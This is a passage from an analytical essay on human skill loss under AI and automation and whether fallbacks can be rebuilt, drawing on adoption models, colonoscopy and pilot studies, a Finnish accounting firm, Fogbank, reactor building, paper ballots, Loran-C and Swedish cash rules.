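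In the simplest version, everyone working alone has the average skill of the whole population. When AI's benefit rises slowly, most people keep working alone until the benefit reaches about 0.925, and then adoption jumps. When the benefit falls again, they keep using AI until the benefit drops to about 0.325, and then adoption collapses. On a graph, the two paths form a loop, which is the standard picture of hysteresis.

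The lower figure makes AI look more valuable than it is when people go back. The crowding penalty in this example reaches 0.25 when everyone uses AI, so by the time people stop using it, AI work earns them less than a tenth of what an expert earns.

Crowding narrows the loop almost entirely by raising the lower threshold, at which people go back to working alone. When few people use AI, there is little crowding, so the adoption threshold hardly moves. When nearly everyone uses it, the crowding penalty is largest, so working alone becomes attractive sooner. In the simplest version of the model, the loop disappears once the maximum penalty reaches about 0.98, nearly the full value of expert work.

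The loop also narrows when each person has her own skill. Frigerio and colleagues ran simulations in which skills adjust about as fast as people change their habits. People who work without AI stay in practice, so they are more skilled than the population average and set a more attractive example. The thresholds in this case are about 0.96 and 0.79, and a penalty of about 0.48 is enough to close the gap between them. The same persistence of habits can split the population into experts and people who can do little without AI. A society might then find it easier to go back as a whole but become more unequal.

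More varied AI output can make dependence harder to reverse, because users who get more distinctive work have less reason to leave. Reducing the maximum penalty from 0.25 to 0.10 lowers the return threshold from 0.79 to 0.65, but lowers the adoption threshold by only about 0.01.

Crowding probably gives little protection to public functions. Two identical slogans are worth less than two different ones, but two claimants in the same circumstances should receive the same decision. A benefit office would lose nothing if every other office used the same system, so crowding would not act as the brake that it is in this model.

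### A collapse that lasts

*The enrichment paradox* comes to a much bleaker conclusion. Its main equation describes human capability, H, which also runs from 0 to 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D is the share of tasks people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The first part of the equation is learning, which requires practice, so it stops when people delegate everything. Learning also depends on how much skill people already have, through the term H + ε, where ε, set at 0.01, is what training can give someone who starts with no skill. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as people delegate more.

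People delegate more whenever AI is more capable than they are, and social pressure speeds this up. As they delegate, they lose skill, which gives them more reason to delegate.

In the paper's simulations of 100 people, human capability stays above 0.80 when K is below 0.80. It is 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and 0.045 at K = 0.95. The drop is steepest at about K = 0.85, which the paper treats as the critical threshold. Under other assumptions about learning, forgetting and social pressure, the threshold is between about 0.82 and 0.92.

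This threshold depends heavily on the set-up. Without random variation, the equations allow a fully skilled population to remain independent at any K below 1. In the simulations, chance pushes people over the boundary at lower values of K. The simulated people also start with a capability of about 0.8 and already delegate a tenth of their tasks. Because the starting point affects the outcome, a population that began with more skill could probably remain independent even with more capable AI.

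#### Had GPT-4 already crossed it?

*The enrichment paradox* connects K with real systems by dividing an AI model's test score by that of human experts, capping the ratio at 1, and averaging it over four tests: general knowledge, programming, medical licensing and the American bar exam. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, just over the threshold, though a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result lowers the average to 0.83. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 in April 2025.

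Taken literally, this means AI passed the critical point in 2023 or soon after, but an exam is a poor stand-in for a job. GPT-4's average of 0.86 combines a perfect ratio on the medical exam with 0.67 on programming, and neither ratio measures what share of a doctor's or programmer's work people would hand over. Three years later, according to the survey figures Nordqvist reported, generative AI accounted for only 6.3% of American working hours. The benchmark score alone is therefore little guide to how far a real population has gone in handing work to AI. The low share of hours does not refute the model, however, because the model does not predict when the collapse will happen.

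The paper also tested some remedies at K = 0.90. One AI-free day in five raises long-run capability from 0.16 to 0.31, and two days in five raise it to 0.53. If AI is unavailable at random a quarter of the time, capability is 0.35 instead of 0.13. These relative improvements are large, but even two AI-free days in five leave people with little more than half of full capability.

In an extended version with two skills, people who delegate one can use the time to develop the other, as long as AI is good at only one of them. Once AI is good at both, people lose both skills.

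### Where the models disagree

| | Lambiotte | Frigerio and colleagues | *The enrichment paradox* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread adoption begins when | AI's benefit is above 1 | AI's benefit is above about 0.925 | AI's capability is above about 0.85 |
| Return begins when | AI's benefit is below 0.32 | AI's benefit is below about 0.325 | People lose access to the AI |
| Learning from no skill | Fastest at the start | Fastest at the start | Very slow at the start |
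| Fitted to data | No | No | Partly |

The similar numbers in this table are mostly a coincidence. The benefit of AI in the first two columns includes its price and convenience, while capability in the third compares AI's ability with a person's. The two return thresholds near 0.32 also have different causes. Lambiotte's central case has no crowding, and the figure from Frigerio and colleagues comes from the version where everyone has average skill.

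The models disagree mainly about whether people go back without intervention. In the first two, they do if AI becomes bad or expensive enough. In *The enrichment paradox* they never do, because even a poor AI is better than a person with no skill, and social pressure keeps people using it. Recovery can start only with an interruption or a rule that forces them to practise.

The recovery time is less clear than the paper suggests. In one place it gives about 2,000 time units to get from zero to half of full capability, and in another, recovery times of 28 to 78 units, depending on ε. Solving the equation with the values behind the first figure, and with AI removed completely, gives about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 is too high because even a learner who stayed at her initial speed would need only 1,000 units, and in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns.

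In the equation, capability also takes about 92 units to fall from 0.8 to 0.05 when people delegate everything. So the paper's warning that a decade of delegation would take centuries to reverse does not follow from these values. The dependent state is very stable while AI remains available, but if people lost access to AI, they could recover in roughly the time they took to decline.

Recovery would still be slower than in Lambiotte's model. At the same nominal speed of learning, someone starting from nothing in *The enrichment paradox* takes more than six times as long to reach half of full skill. The reason is the assumption that learning needs existing skill. If ε were zero, a population that had lost all its skill could never relearn any of it, and that permanence would follow directly from the assumption. Lambiotte's workers learn fastest as complete beginners, even if nobody is left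 to teach them.

#### What the data can support

None of the models has passed a serious test of its thresholds. Lambiotte did not calibrate his model to any data, and its exact thresholds change if people copy each other by a different rule. Frigerio and colleagues describe how researchers could measure the key quantities, mainly how quickly unused skills fade and how long people stick with a way of working, but the numbers they use are only illustrative.

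*The enrichment paradox* estimates the speed of forgetting separately for students, colonoscopy specialists, satellite navigation users and airline pilots. Each estimate comes from a single reported decline over a single period. Adjusting one parameter can always make the model match one number, so the match is not evidence for the model. It also gives no information about what happens after people stop using the tool.

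The second test uses scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model uses internet use as a proxy for delegation and accounts for about 95% of the variation across 102 scores. But average mathematics scores in the wealthy countries of the OECD fell from 500 to 472 over the period, and most of the drop, 17 points, came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools. Changes in curriculum and in who takes the test could also explain part of the decline. Chatbots cannot have contributed much, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022.

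Park and colleagues acknowledge in *The enrichment paradox* that evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay, but that the threshold is still a hypothesis. Hysteresis in the other two models is also a hypothesis. It is reasonable to assume that people lose skills they don't use, but whether a whole population then gets stuck without them depends on how it relearns.

Real professions probably fall somewhere between the models' assumptions about learning. A medical student who has never read a scan can learn to do so, as Lambiotte assumes, because radiologists are there to teach her. If the last radiologists had retired, her progress would look more like the slow start in *The enrichment paradox*, even with the same ability and effort. The number of people who can still teach a skill may therefore matter more for going back than the average skill of those who use AI.

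## How quickly is human expertise lost, and how long does it take to rebuild?

The models of skill loss depend on how fast people forget and how fast they relearn, but researchers have rarely measured either rate in a working profession. They know more about forgetting because they can study it wherever a tool comes into use, while studying relearning requires someone to take the tool away.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

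In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The AI was then on for some days and off for others, chosen at random, so the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, still did many without it. The study compared 648 of these unaided examinations with 795 from the three months before the AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

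The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot show why the rate fell. Something else that changed around the same time could be responsible. For example, the clinics became much busier after Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let them take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

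The detection rate in examinations done with AI was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. This does not resolve the question. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or the heavier workload may have lowered detection on all days, with the AI adding a few points on the days it was used.

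Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that two other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The average number of adenomas found per examination is weak evidence against deskilling, because it fell by about a fifth, in line with the detection rate, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance. The other measure is more reassuring, since the doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before.

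In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may move their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

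#### After the AI was removed

A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing what happens when doctors return to working without AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They analysed 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

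| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been before AI (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's estimate, 0.69, is below that range, although the two studies counted different growths.

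Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a clinic could restore its old detection rate in weeks by switching the system off, without retraining its doctors.

The Norwegian results have other possible explanations. AI did not help the experienced doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed between the average dates of their examinations in the first and third phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14.

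A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a comment on the study, calls the result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years anyway.

### Which skills fade first

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, switching off different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, but only two practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off.

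The pilots could still fly by hand. While descending towards the airport without either aid, they strayed from the assigned course in one of 48 cases. They missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, and 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2%. With so few pilots, these differences could be due to chance.

The pilots did worse at some tasks with part of the automation off than with all of it off. In an aborted landing, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand but kept the flight director and automatic throttle, and two when they flew without these aids. An organisation that plans to fall back on part of its automated system may therefore need to practise that arrangement separately.

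Pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. All 16 had learned to navigate by radio beacon, but none still practised it, because a flight computer now does the navigating. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it. But when they had to keep track of the whole route themselves, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of almost 4,700 feet. In the hand-flying tests, where the computer still kept track of the route, the average miss was under 1,000 feet. Pilots also struggled to recognise faulty instruments after the experimenters secretly disabled the warnings.

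About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without aids. Their performance on the thinking tasks was correlated with how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. This suggests that actively supervising a system may preserve some skill, though a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence.

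The study tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how fast the skills faded. Casner and colleagues describe an older experiment that gives some idea. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to a good standard, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they were significantly worse at remembering procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

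Long experience does not seem to replace recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a test of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total experience did. This is one reason regulators require pilots to keep practising.

Many of the functions that organisations now give to AI involve no physical skill. A benefit caseworker has to remember rules, notice what is missing from a file and decide what to do next, which is more like navigating a plane than steering it. If pilots are a guide, these mental skills are the ones to worry about first.

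### Skills that newcomers never learn

The 747 pilots had all learned to navigate by beacon before they stopped doing it. People who enter a profession after its work has been automated may never learn to do it unaided. An organisation that wanted people to do the work again would have to teach them from the beginning, and it would not discover this by asking experienced staff how rusty they feel.

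Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment in which professional software engineers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Engineers with an AI assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards than those without one and did not finish significantly faster, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) also notes in its review of such experiments. Screen recordings showed that engineers who engaged with the material tended to learn it, while those who delegated the work tended not to. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who delegated may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

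Other experiments show that AI assistance does not have to harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some of their 211 participants an AI assistant and later tested everyone without it. Those who had used it scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who had asked the assistant for explanations gained most, while those who had asked it to write text lost their gains without it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help improved performance at the time but harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

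So a workplace could use AI to train its juniors faster, as long as they still do the thinking. But these experiments measured learning over hours or days, while a profession needs people to keep learning for years and employers to hire them. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Researchers still dispute how much of the decline was caused by AI.

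A halt in hiring can do great damage to a profession long before anyone notices. Suppose a profession has 4,000 members, evenly spread over 40-year careers, and employers stop taking on beginners. It then loses 100 people a year. After five years, 3,500 remain, all of them experienced, so the profession may look stronger than ever if judged by its members' average skill. After 20 years, only half are left, and everyone who could teach a beginner is at least halfway to retirement. If hiring then resumes and training takes five years, the first new recruits will qualify in year 25, by which time another 500 people will have left.

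### How strong is the evidence?

Margondai and colleagues describe the field evidence for deskilling by AI as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation, and some small or correlational findings. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skills after using AI.

Earlier technologies also give some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, which found that people who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom experiments, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

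These findings are good evidence against the claim that AI makes people stupid in general, but weaker evidence about whether someone could take back a particular job. A retired accountant can have a sharp mind and still be unable to prepare a tax return by hand. The students who used calculators also had a mathematics teacher, while a caseworker who uses an AI system may have no one teaching them casework.

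Experiments since at least 1971 have shown that skills fade without practice. Field evidence has not established how much skill today's AI users have lost, or how long they would take to recover it. Casner's pilots and the Polish doctors also kept their jobs and still did some of the work themselves, so neither study shows what happens when an automated system does a task completely for years. A company in Finland is unusually informative on this question.

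### The accountants who had forgotten a step

The company, which researchers call AccComp to protect its identity, has nearly 1,000 employees and does the accounts of other firms. Part of that work concerns fixed assets, such as buildings and machines, which lose value over time. Finnish rules allow a firm to record a different loss of value in its accounts than on its tax return. If a machine loses €20,000 in the accounts but only €15,000 on the tax return, the accountant has to keep track of the €5,000 difference. After several years of mistakes, the source of a mismatch is very hard to find.

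AccComp bought specialised software that did all of this. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software produced a finished tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

In 2015, managers replaced the company's old software with a general accounting system because they wanted the whole company on one platform. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) says the company had used the old software for over a decade. A fuller account by the same team, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), gives seven years, from 2008.

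Before the change, managers asked the accountants which features the new system should have. The accountants could not list them all, because they no longer knew everything the old system did. The company left out what somebody had called a "luxury feature". It turned out to be the step that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures, and nobody did this step for a year or more. Then clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets didn't match.

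#### Why nobody had noticed

The software had worked almost perfectly. The tax office's questions about errors, once frequent, nearly stopped, so the accountants had good reason to trust the software. They rarely opened the function that explained its calculations, and some sent off the finished reports without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents.

As a sensible precaution, AccComp had made one accountant responsible for tracking changes in the law and teaching them to the others. But the others did not have to attend outside training, nobody tested their knowledge, and one recalled paying little attention in the internal sessions because the software would apply the new rules anyway. The accountant who tracked the changes disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards.

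The accountants also differed in how much they had to learn or relearn. One had done the work by hand before the software arrived but had forgotten how. Another had started at about the same time as the software and had never learned the manual procedure. Until 2015 this difference was not visible, because both could produce a correct tax form by pressing a button.

#### How they recovered

AccComp first paid the old software's supplier to find the errors and produce correct tax reports. Its own accountants studied the law and the software's manual, and asked colleagues in other departments for help. They could still open old client records in the software, so they copied its forms into spreadsheets and worked out how it had reached its results. Managers sent the accountants on courses, which were compulsory this time, and had them write manuals for their successors.

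By the middle of 2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues do not say that they had fully recovered, and nobody measured their ability before, during or after the automation. The account is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, only a few of whom had done this work both with the old software and without it. It is persuasive evidence of how the loss happened, but two years is only a rough estimate of how long recovery takes.

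AccComp also chose not to return fully to manual work. It tried to automate the repetitive parts again in its new system, and the team's manager thought automation was the only way to make money from such work. He still valued what his staff had relearned, because they could now tell when a figure looked wrong.

AccComp had several advantages that a user of modern AI might lack. The old software followed fixed rules, so the accountants could work out its calculations from its results. The rules came from published law, and a supplier with the missing expertise was still in business. An AI system trained on millions of past cases may give good answers without following any procedure that a person could copy into a spreadsheet.

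### When a whole industry loses the skill

AccComp could buy help from people who had never stopped doing the work, but a country that wants to revive an industry it has abandoned may find that the experts are retired, dead or abroad.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked whether the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that the work depended heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but have not written down, and perhaps could not. Computer simulations only approximated a nuclear explosion, so designers had to judge which results to trust. They learned to do this by working with experienced colleagues and comparing their own predictions with test results.

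As further evidence, MacKenzie and Spinardi considered how long other countries took to build their first bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the first Soviet test came in 1949. Britain had sent scientists to work on the American project, but its first test still came more than five years after it decided, in January 1947, to build a bomb. The American laboratory at Los Alamos had carried out a successful test a little over two years after opening. The comparison is imperfect because producing the plutonium took up much of the time.

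Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) concluded that if designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". A later government could still build them, but it would have to rediscover some of what the designers had known.

#### Fogbank

The United States experienced this on a small scale with Fogbank, the code name of a secret material used in the W76, a submarine-launched nuclear warhead. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank.

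The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the United States needed to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, again, the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The agency built a new plant but had trouble producing usable material until 2008. The problems cost about $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by roughly a year.

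The explanation appeared in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in a Los Alamos journal. The new workers had followed the old process, but one of their ingredients now went through a cleaning step that removed an impurity the material needed to work. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have put this in their records, however carefully they kept them.

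Once the engineers understood the impurity, they could control the material's quality better than the original plant had. They had money, a customer that could not easily accept a substitute, and tests that showed whether each batch was good enough. Without those tests, they might have made the wrong material for years.

#### Building reactors again

France began building the last of its older generation of nuclear reactors in 1991 and did not start another until 2007, at Flamanville in Normandy. The state-owned company EDF expected to finish it in 2012 for €3.3 billion. EDF connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024 and put the construction cost at about €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. In an official inquiry in 2019, Jean-Martin Folz blamed a widespread loss of skills, including in welding, along with poor project management and an unrealistic plan.

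American builders had a similar experience at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where two reactors started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate of $14 billion.

The reactor designs were also new, so forgotten skills can't explain all of this. China started building two reactors of the Flamanville type at Taishan in 2009 and 2010, and both were running commercially within about ten years. These were late too, so the design itself was difficult. But China had been building other reactors all along, and it finished in little more than half the time that France needed. Lost skill plausibly explains part of the difference, though the countries also differ in wages, regulation and much else.

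### What determines the time to rebuild

Recovery took about two years at AccComp. Fogbank took most of a decade from the decision to the finished material, and Flamanville took 17 years. These periods include building plants and fixing designs, so they measure more than relearning. They also don't correspond to how long people had been out of practice. AccComp had relied on its software for at least seven years, and Oak Ridge had stopped making Fogbank only 11 years before the government wanted it again.

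A better guide to rebuilding time is how much of the missing knowledge people can get from documents or from somebody who still has it. The accountants could read the law and telephone the supplier. The Fogbank engineers had incomplete records and few former workers to ask, and they had to discover by experiment something nobody had ever known. An organisation can test this in advance by asking a newcomer to do the work from the manual alone. Wherever the newcomer gets stuck, the manual is missing something that experienced staff know from memory.

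How quickly expertise can be rebuilt also depends on how often learners can try the work and find out whether they got it right. A doctor learning colonoscopy may do several in a day and often learn within minutes whether a colleague saw something she missed. An accountant preparing annual tax returns may wait a year to hear about a mistake. If each needed five rounds of feedback to learn, the doctor might finish in a week and the accountant in five years, even with equal talent and teaching. A company building one reactor at a time, at ten years each, would need 50 years.

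Simulators can shorten training, as they do for pilots, if somebody knows the work well enough to design realistic exercises. Otherwise, learners have to practise on real cases that the AI system might have handled better. A benefit office that wants capable caseworkers in five years may have to accept slower decisions for some claimants now.

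## Can a dismantled fallback be brought back?

A fallback needs equipment as well as trained people, and an organisation may have disposed of that equipment. In the past 25 years, several countries have retired an older technology and later reconsidered. These cases are weak evidence about expert judgement, because the replacements were voting computers, satellites, card payments and internet telephones rather than AI, but they are much better evidence about equipment, suppliers and money.

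### Paper ballots

After the 2000 US presidential election, officials in Florida spent weeks arguing over half-punched ballot cards. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which paid states to replace their voting equipment. Many states bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only in computer memory. Georgia used paperless machines from 2002 to 2019, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

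If a paperless voting machine miscounts, officials can't recount the votes, because they can only get the same total from the same machine. Computer scientists objected from the start, but only the Russian cyberattacks on election systems in 2016 made it a national concern. Around a quarter of voters then lived in places with paperless equipment, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. States moved back to paper with the help of more than $800 million in federal money. Before the 2024 election, the Brennan Center estimated that nearly 99% of registered voters lived where they could cast a ballot with a paper record. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *United in Security* (2026) puts the figure at 96%.

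The return to paper ballots could be quick. Virginia's election board withdrew its approval of paperless machines in September 2017, and the 22 counties and cities that still used them had paper ballots and scanners ready for the November election. Georgia took about a year and signed a contract for about $107 million.

Neither state went back to counting everything by hand. The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that 69% of voters nationwide have hand-marked ballots and 27% have ballot-marking devices, touch screens that print the voter's choices on paper. Scanners count nearly all of these ballots. In the system Georgia bought, the scanner read a barcode that no voter could check, although the candidates' names were printed next to it. The paper still worked as a fallback. In November 2020, Georgia's election workers used the printed names to count five million presidential votes by hand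 in less than a week.

A few places have still not made the change. Votebeat (2025), an election news site, lists Louisiana and a handful of counties in Texas, Mississippi, Tennessee and Indiana, most of them rural and short of money. PolitiFact lists only Louisiana, where officials have tried for years to replace the machines but run into political infighting and complaints from bidders. The federal Election Assistance Commission, or EAC (2025), has urged the remaining offices to switch, and its newest guidelines require paper ballots before it will certify a voting system, but states don't have to follow them.

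#### The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany

By 2006, nearly all Dutch voters were voting on computers, most of which were made by Nedap. That October, a campaign group showed on television that somebody with a few minutes' access to a Nedap machine could change how it counted votes. The intelligence service also found that radio emissions from another company's model could reveal how people were voting. The government banned that model three weeks before a general election, and Amsterdam voted with pencil and paper.

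*No e-voting in Germany*, published by EDRi, a European association of digital rights groups, reports that the hack led to a moratorium on voting machines. In 2008 the Dutch government withdrew its approval of the existing paperless systems and rejected a proposal to develop new ones, according to The Brad Blog's *German High Court* (2009). The reversal took less than two years, even though hardly anyone in the country still voted on paper. Dutch voters have used a red pencil ever since, and poll workers accept longer nights of counting.

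Ireland spent far more on a change it never completed. It bought about 7,500 Nedap machines, tried some of them in 2002 and planned to use them nationwide in June 2004. An independent commission would not vouch for their accuracy and secrecy, so the government called off the plan. It paid to store the machines for years, abandoned the project in 2009 and sold them for scrap in 2012 for about €70,000. The total cost was about €55 million. But most Irish voters had gone on using pencil and paper, so the country never lost its fallback.

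Germany had also kept most of its paper voting. It first used voting machines in the 1999 European election, according to the Federal Returning Officer, who runs national elections. There were 299 voting districts in the 2005 federal election, and machines were used in 39 of them, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). Two voters complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in March 2009 that this use had been unconstitutional. According to the court's *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge.

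The court still allowed computers in elections, for example if a machine also recorded each vote in a form that people could check. But nobody has moved to introduce such a machine, according to *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany*, published by NDI, an American organisation that supports democratic institutions abroad. A rule like this protects a fallback, though that is not its purpose, because an authority that has to let ordinary people check the count already has most of what it needs to count without the machine.

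### Radio navigation

Loran-C was a network of land-based radio transmitters that ships and aircraft used to find their position. A receiver measured the difference in arrival time between signals from two transmitters, which placed it somewhere along a curve on the map. A third transmitter gave a second curve, and the receiver was where the two curves crossed.

The satellite-based Global Positioning System (GPS) is much more accurate than Loran-C, so by the 2000s few navigators still relied on the older system. President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete in May 2009, and the Coast Guard began shutting it down in February 2010, according to *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a page in the US government's GPS archive. The administration expected the shutdown to save about $36 million a year.

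GPS signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and are so faint on arrival that a cheap transmitter can drown them out, a weakness Loran-C did not share. Losing them would affect telephone networks, power grids and stock exchanges as well as navigation, because all three set their clocks by GPS.

The government knew about this problem before it closed Loran-C. In 2004, President Bush ordered the Department of Transportation to work with the Department of Homeland Security on a backup for GPS. The obvious candidate was eLoran, an upgraded Loran-C with more accurate timing. Both the Bush and Obama administrations promised to build it but did not, according to the RNT Foundation's *President Signs Law Requiring Demo of GPS Backup System* (2017). The foundation is not neutral, since it campaigns for such a backup, but the official history also records that Congress debated an upgrade in 2009 and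 then allowed the closure.

In December 2018, Congress and President Trump gave the Secretary of Transportation two years to set up a land-based backup for GPS timing (RNT Foundation, *President signs National GPS Timing Resilience and Security Act*, 2018). Under the law, this duty was "subject to the availability of appropriations" (RNT Foundation, *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS*, 2026). Congress never provided the money to build the system.

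The Department of Transportation (2021) sent Congress a report a month after the deadline for having the backup in place. The department had tested equipment from eleven companies and concluded that the country would need a mixture of technologies. The Department of Homeland Security had argued in 2020 that users should protect themselves against short interruptions. In June 2026, nearly eight years after the president signed the law, the RNT Foundation was still asking for the backup it provided for.

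#### Britain and South Korea

Britain's lighthouse authorities started an eLoran service for ships along the east coast in 2014. It relied on transmitters in neighbouring countries, and when France and Norway closed theirs at the end of 2015, Britain was left with one, at Anthorn in Cumbria. Anthorn could still broadcast the time, which takes only one transmitter, but ships could not work out their position from that signal alone. In late 2025 the British government announced £71 million to develop a new national eLoran system.

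South Korea had a stronger reason to act, because North Korea had repeatedly jammed GPS since 2010. Over 16 days in 2012, more than 1,000 aircraft and about 250 ships reported interference. South Korea also still had working Loran-C stations at Pohang and Gwangju. After early tenders failed, it began a new project in 2016 to upgrade the stations and add a test transmitter at Incheon. Tests near Incheon later gave positions accurate to about 20 metres, which is good enough to bring a ship near a harbour but much less accurate than GPS.

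#### Navigating by the stars

The US Navy brought back a much older fallback at almost no expense. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the height of the sun and stars above the horizon. It resumed in 2015 because of worries about attacks on GPS. Officers could still buy sextants, the government still published the almanac, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the Naval Academy mainly had to find room for it in the timetable.

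It found about three hours to teach celestial navigation. That is enough to introduce the method but far too little to make anyone good at it, because people quickly forget procedures they do not practise. A sextant also replaces only one use of GPS. It can locate a ship to within a few miles, but it cannot provide the timing signal used to synchronise power grids.

### Cash

Sweden and Norway are trying to preserve cash as a fallback before it disappears. The amount of cash in circulation in Sweden has almost halved since 2008, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, reported in its *Payments Report 2025* that many small shops have stopped accepting cash. When fewer shops take cash, people have less reason to carry it, which gives the remaining shops less reason to accept it.

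Since 1 July 2026, Swedish food shops and chemists have had to accept cash at staffed checkouts, with some exceptions. According to the Swedish parliament's summary, *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, banks must offer enough places across the country for people to deposit cash, and businesses must have somewhere to pay in their takings and get change. The parliament also asked the government to look into extending the duty to accept cash to some public services.

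The law is partly meant to help people who find it hard to pay digitally, especially the elderly. But security has become the more urgent reason for it since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In Riksbank's *Introduce obligation to accept cash and strengthen banks' responsibility for cash*, governor Erik Thedéen cites the international situation, cyberattacks and power cuts in southern Europe as reasons for keeping a way to pay when the internet is down. Riksbank's *Aino Bunge* (2026), a speech by the deputy governor, explains the bank's recommendation that households also keep about 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) in cash at home for each adult.

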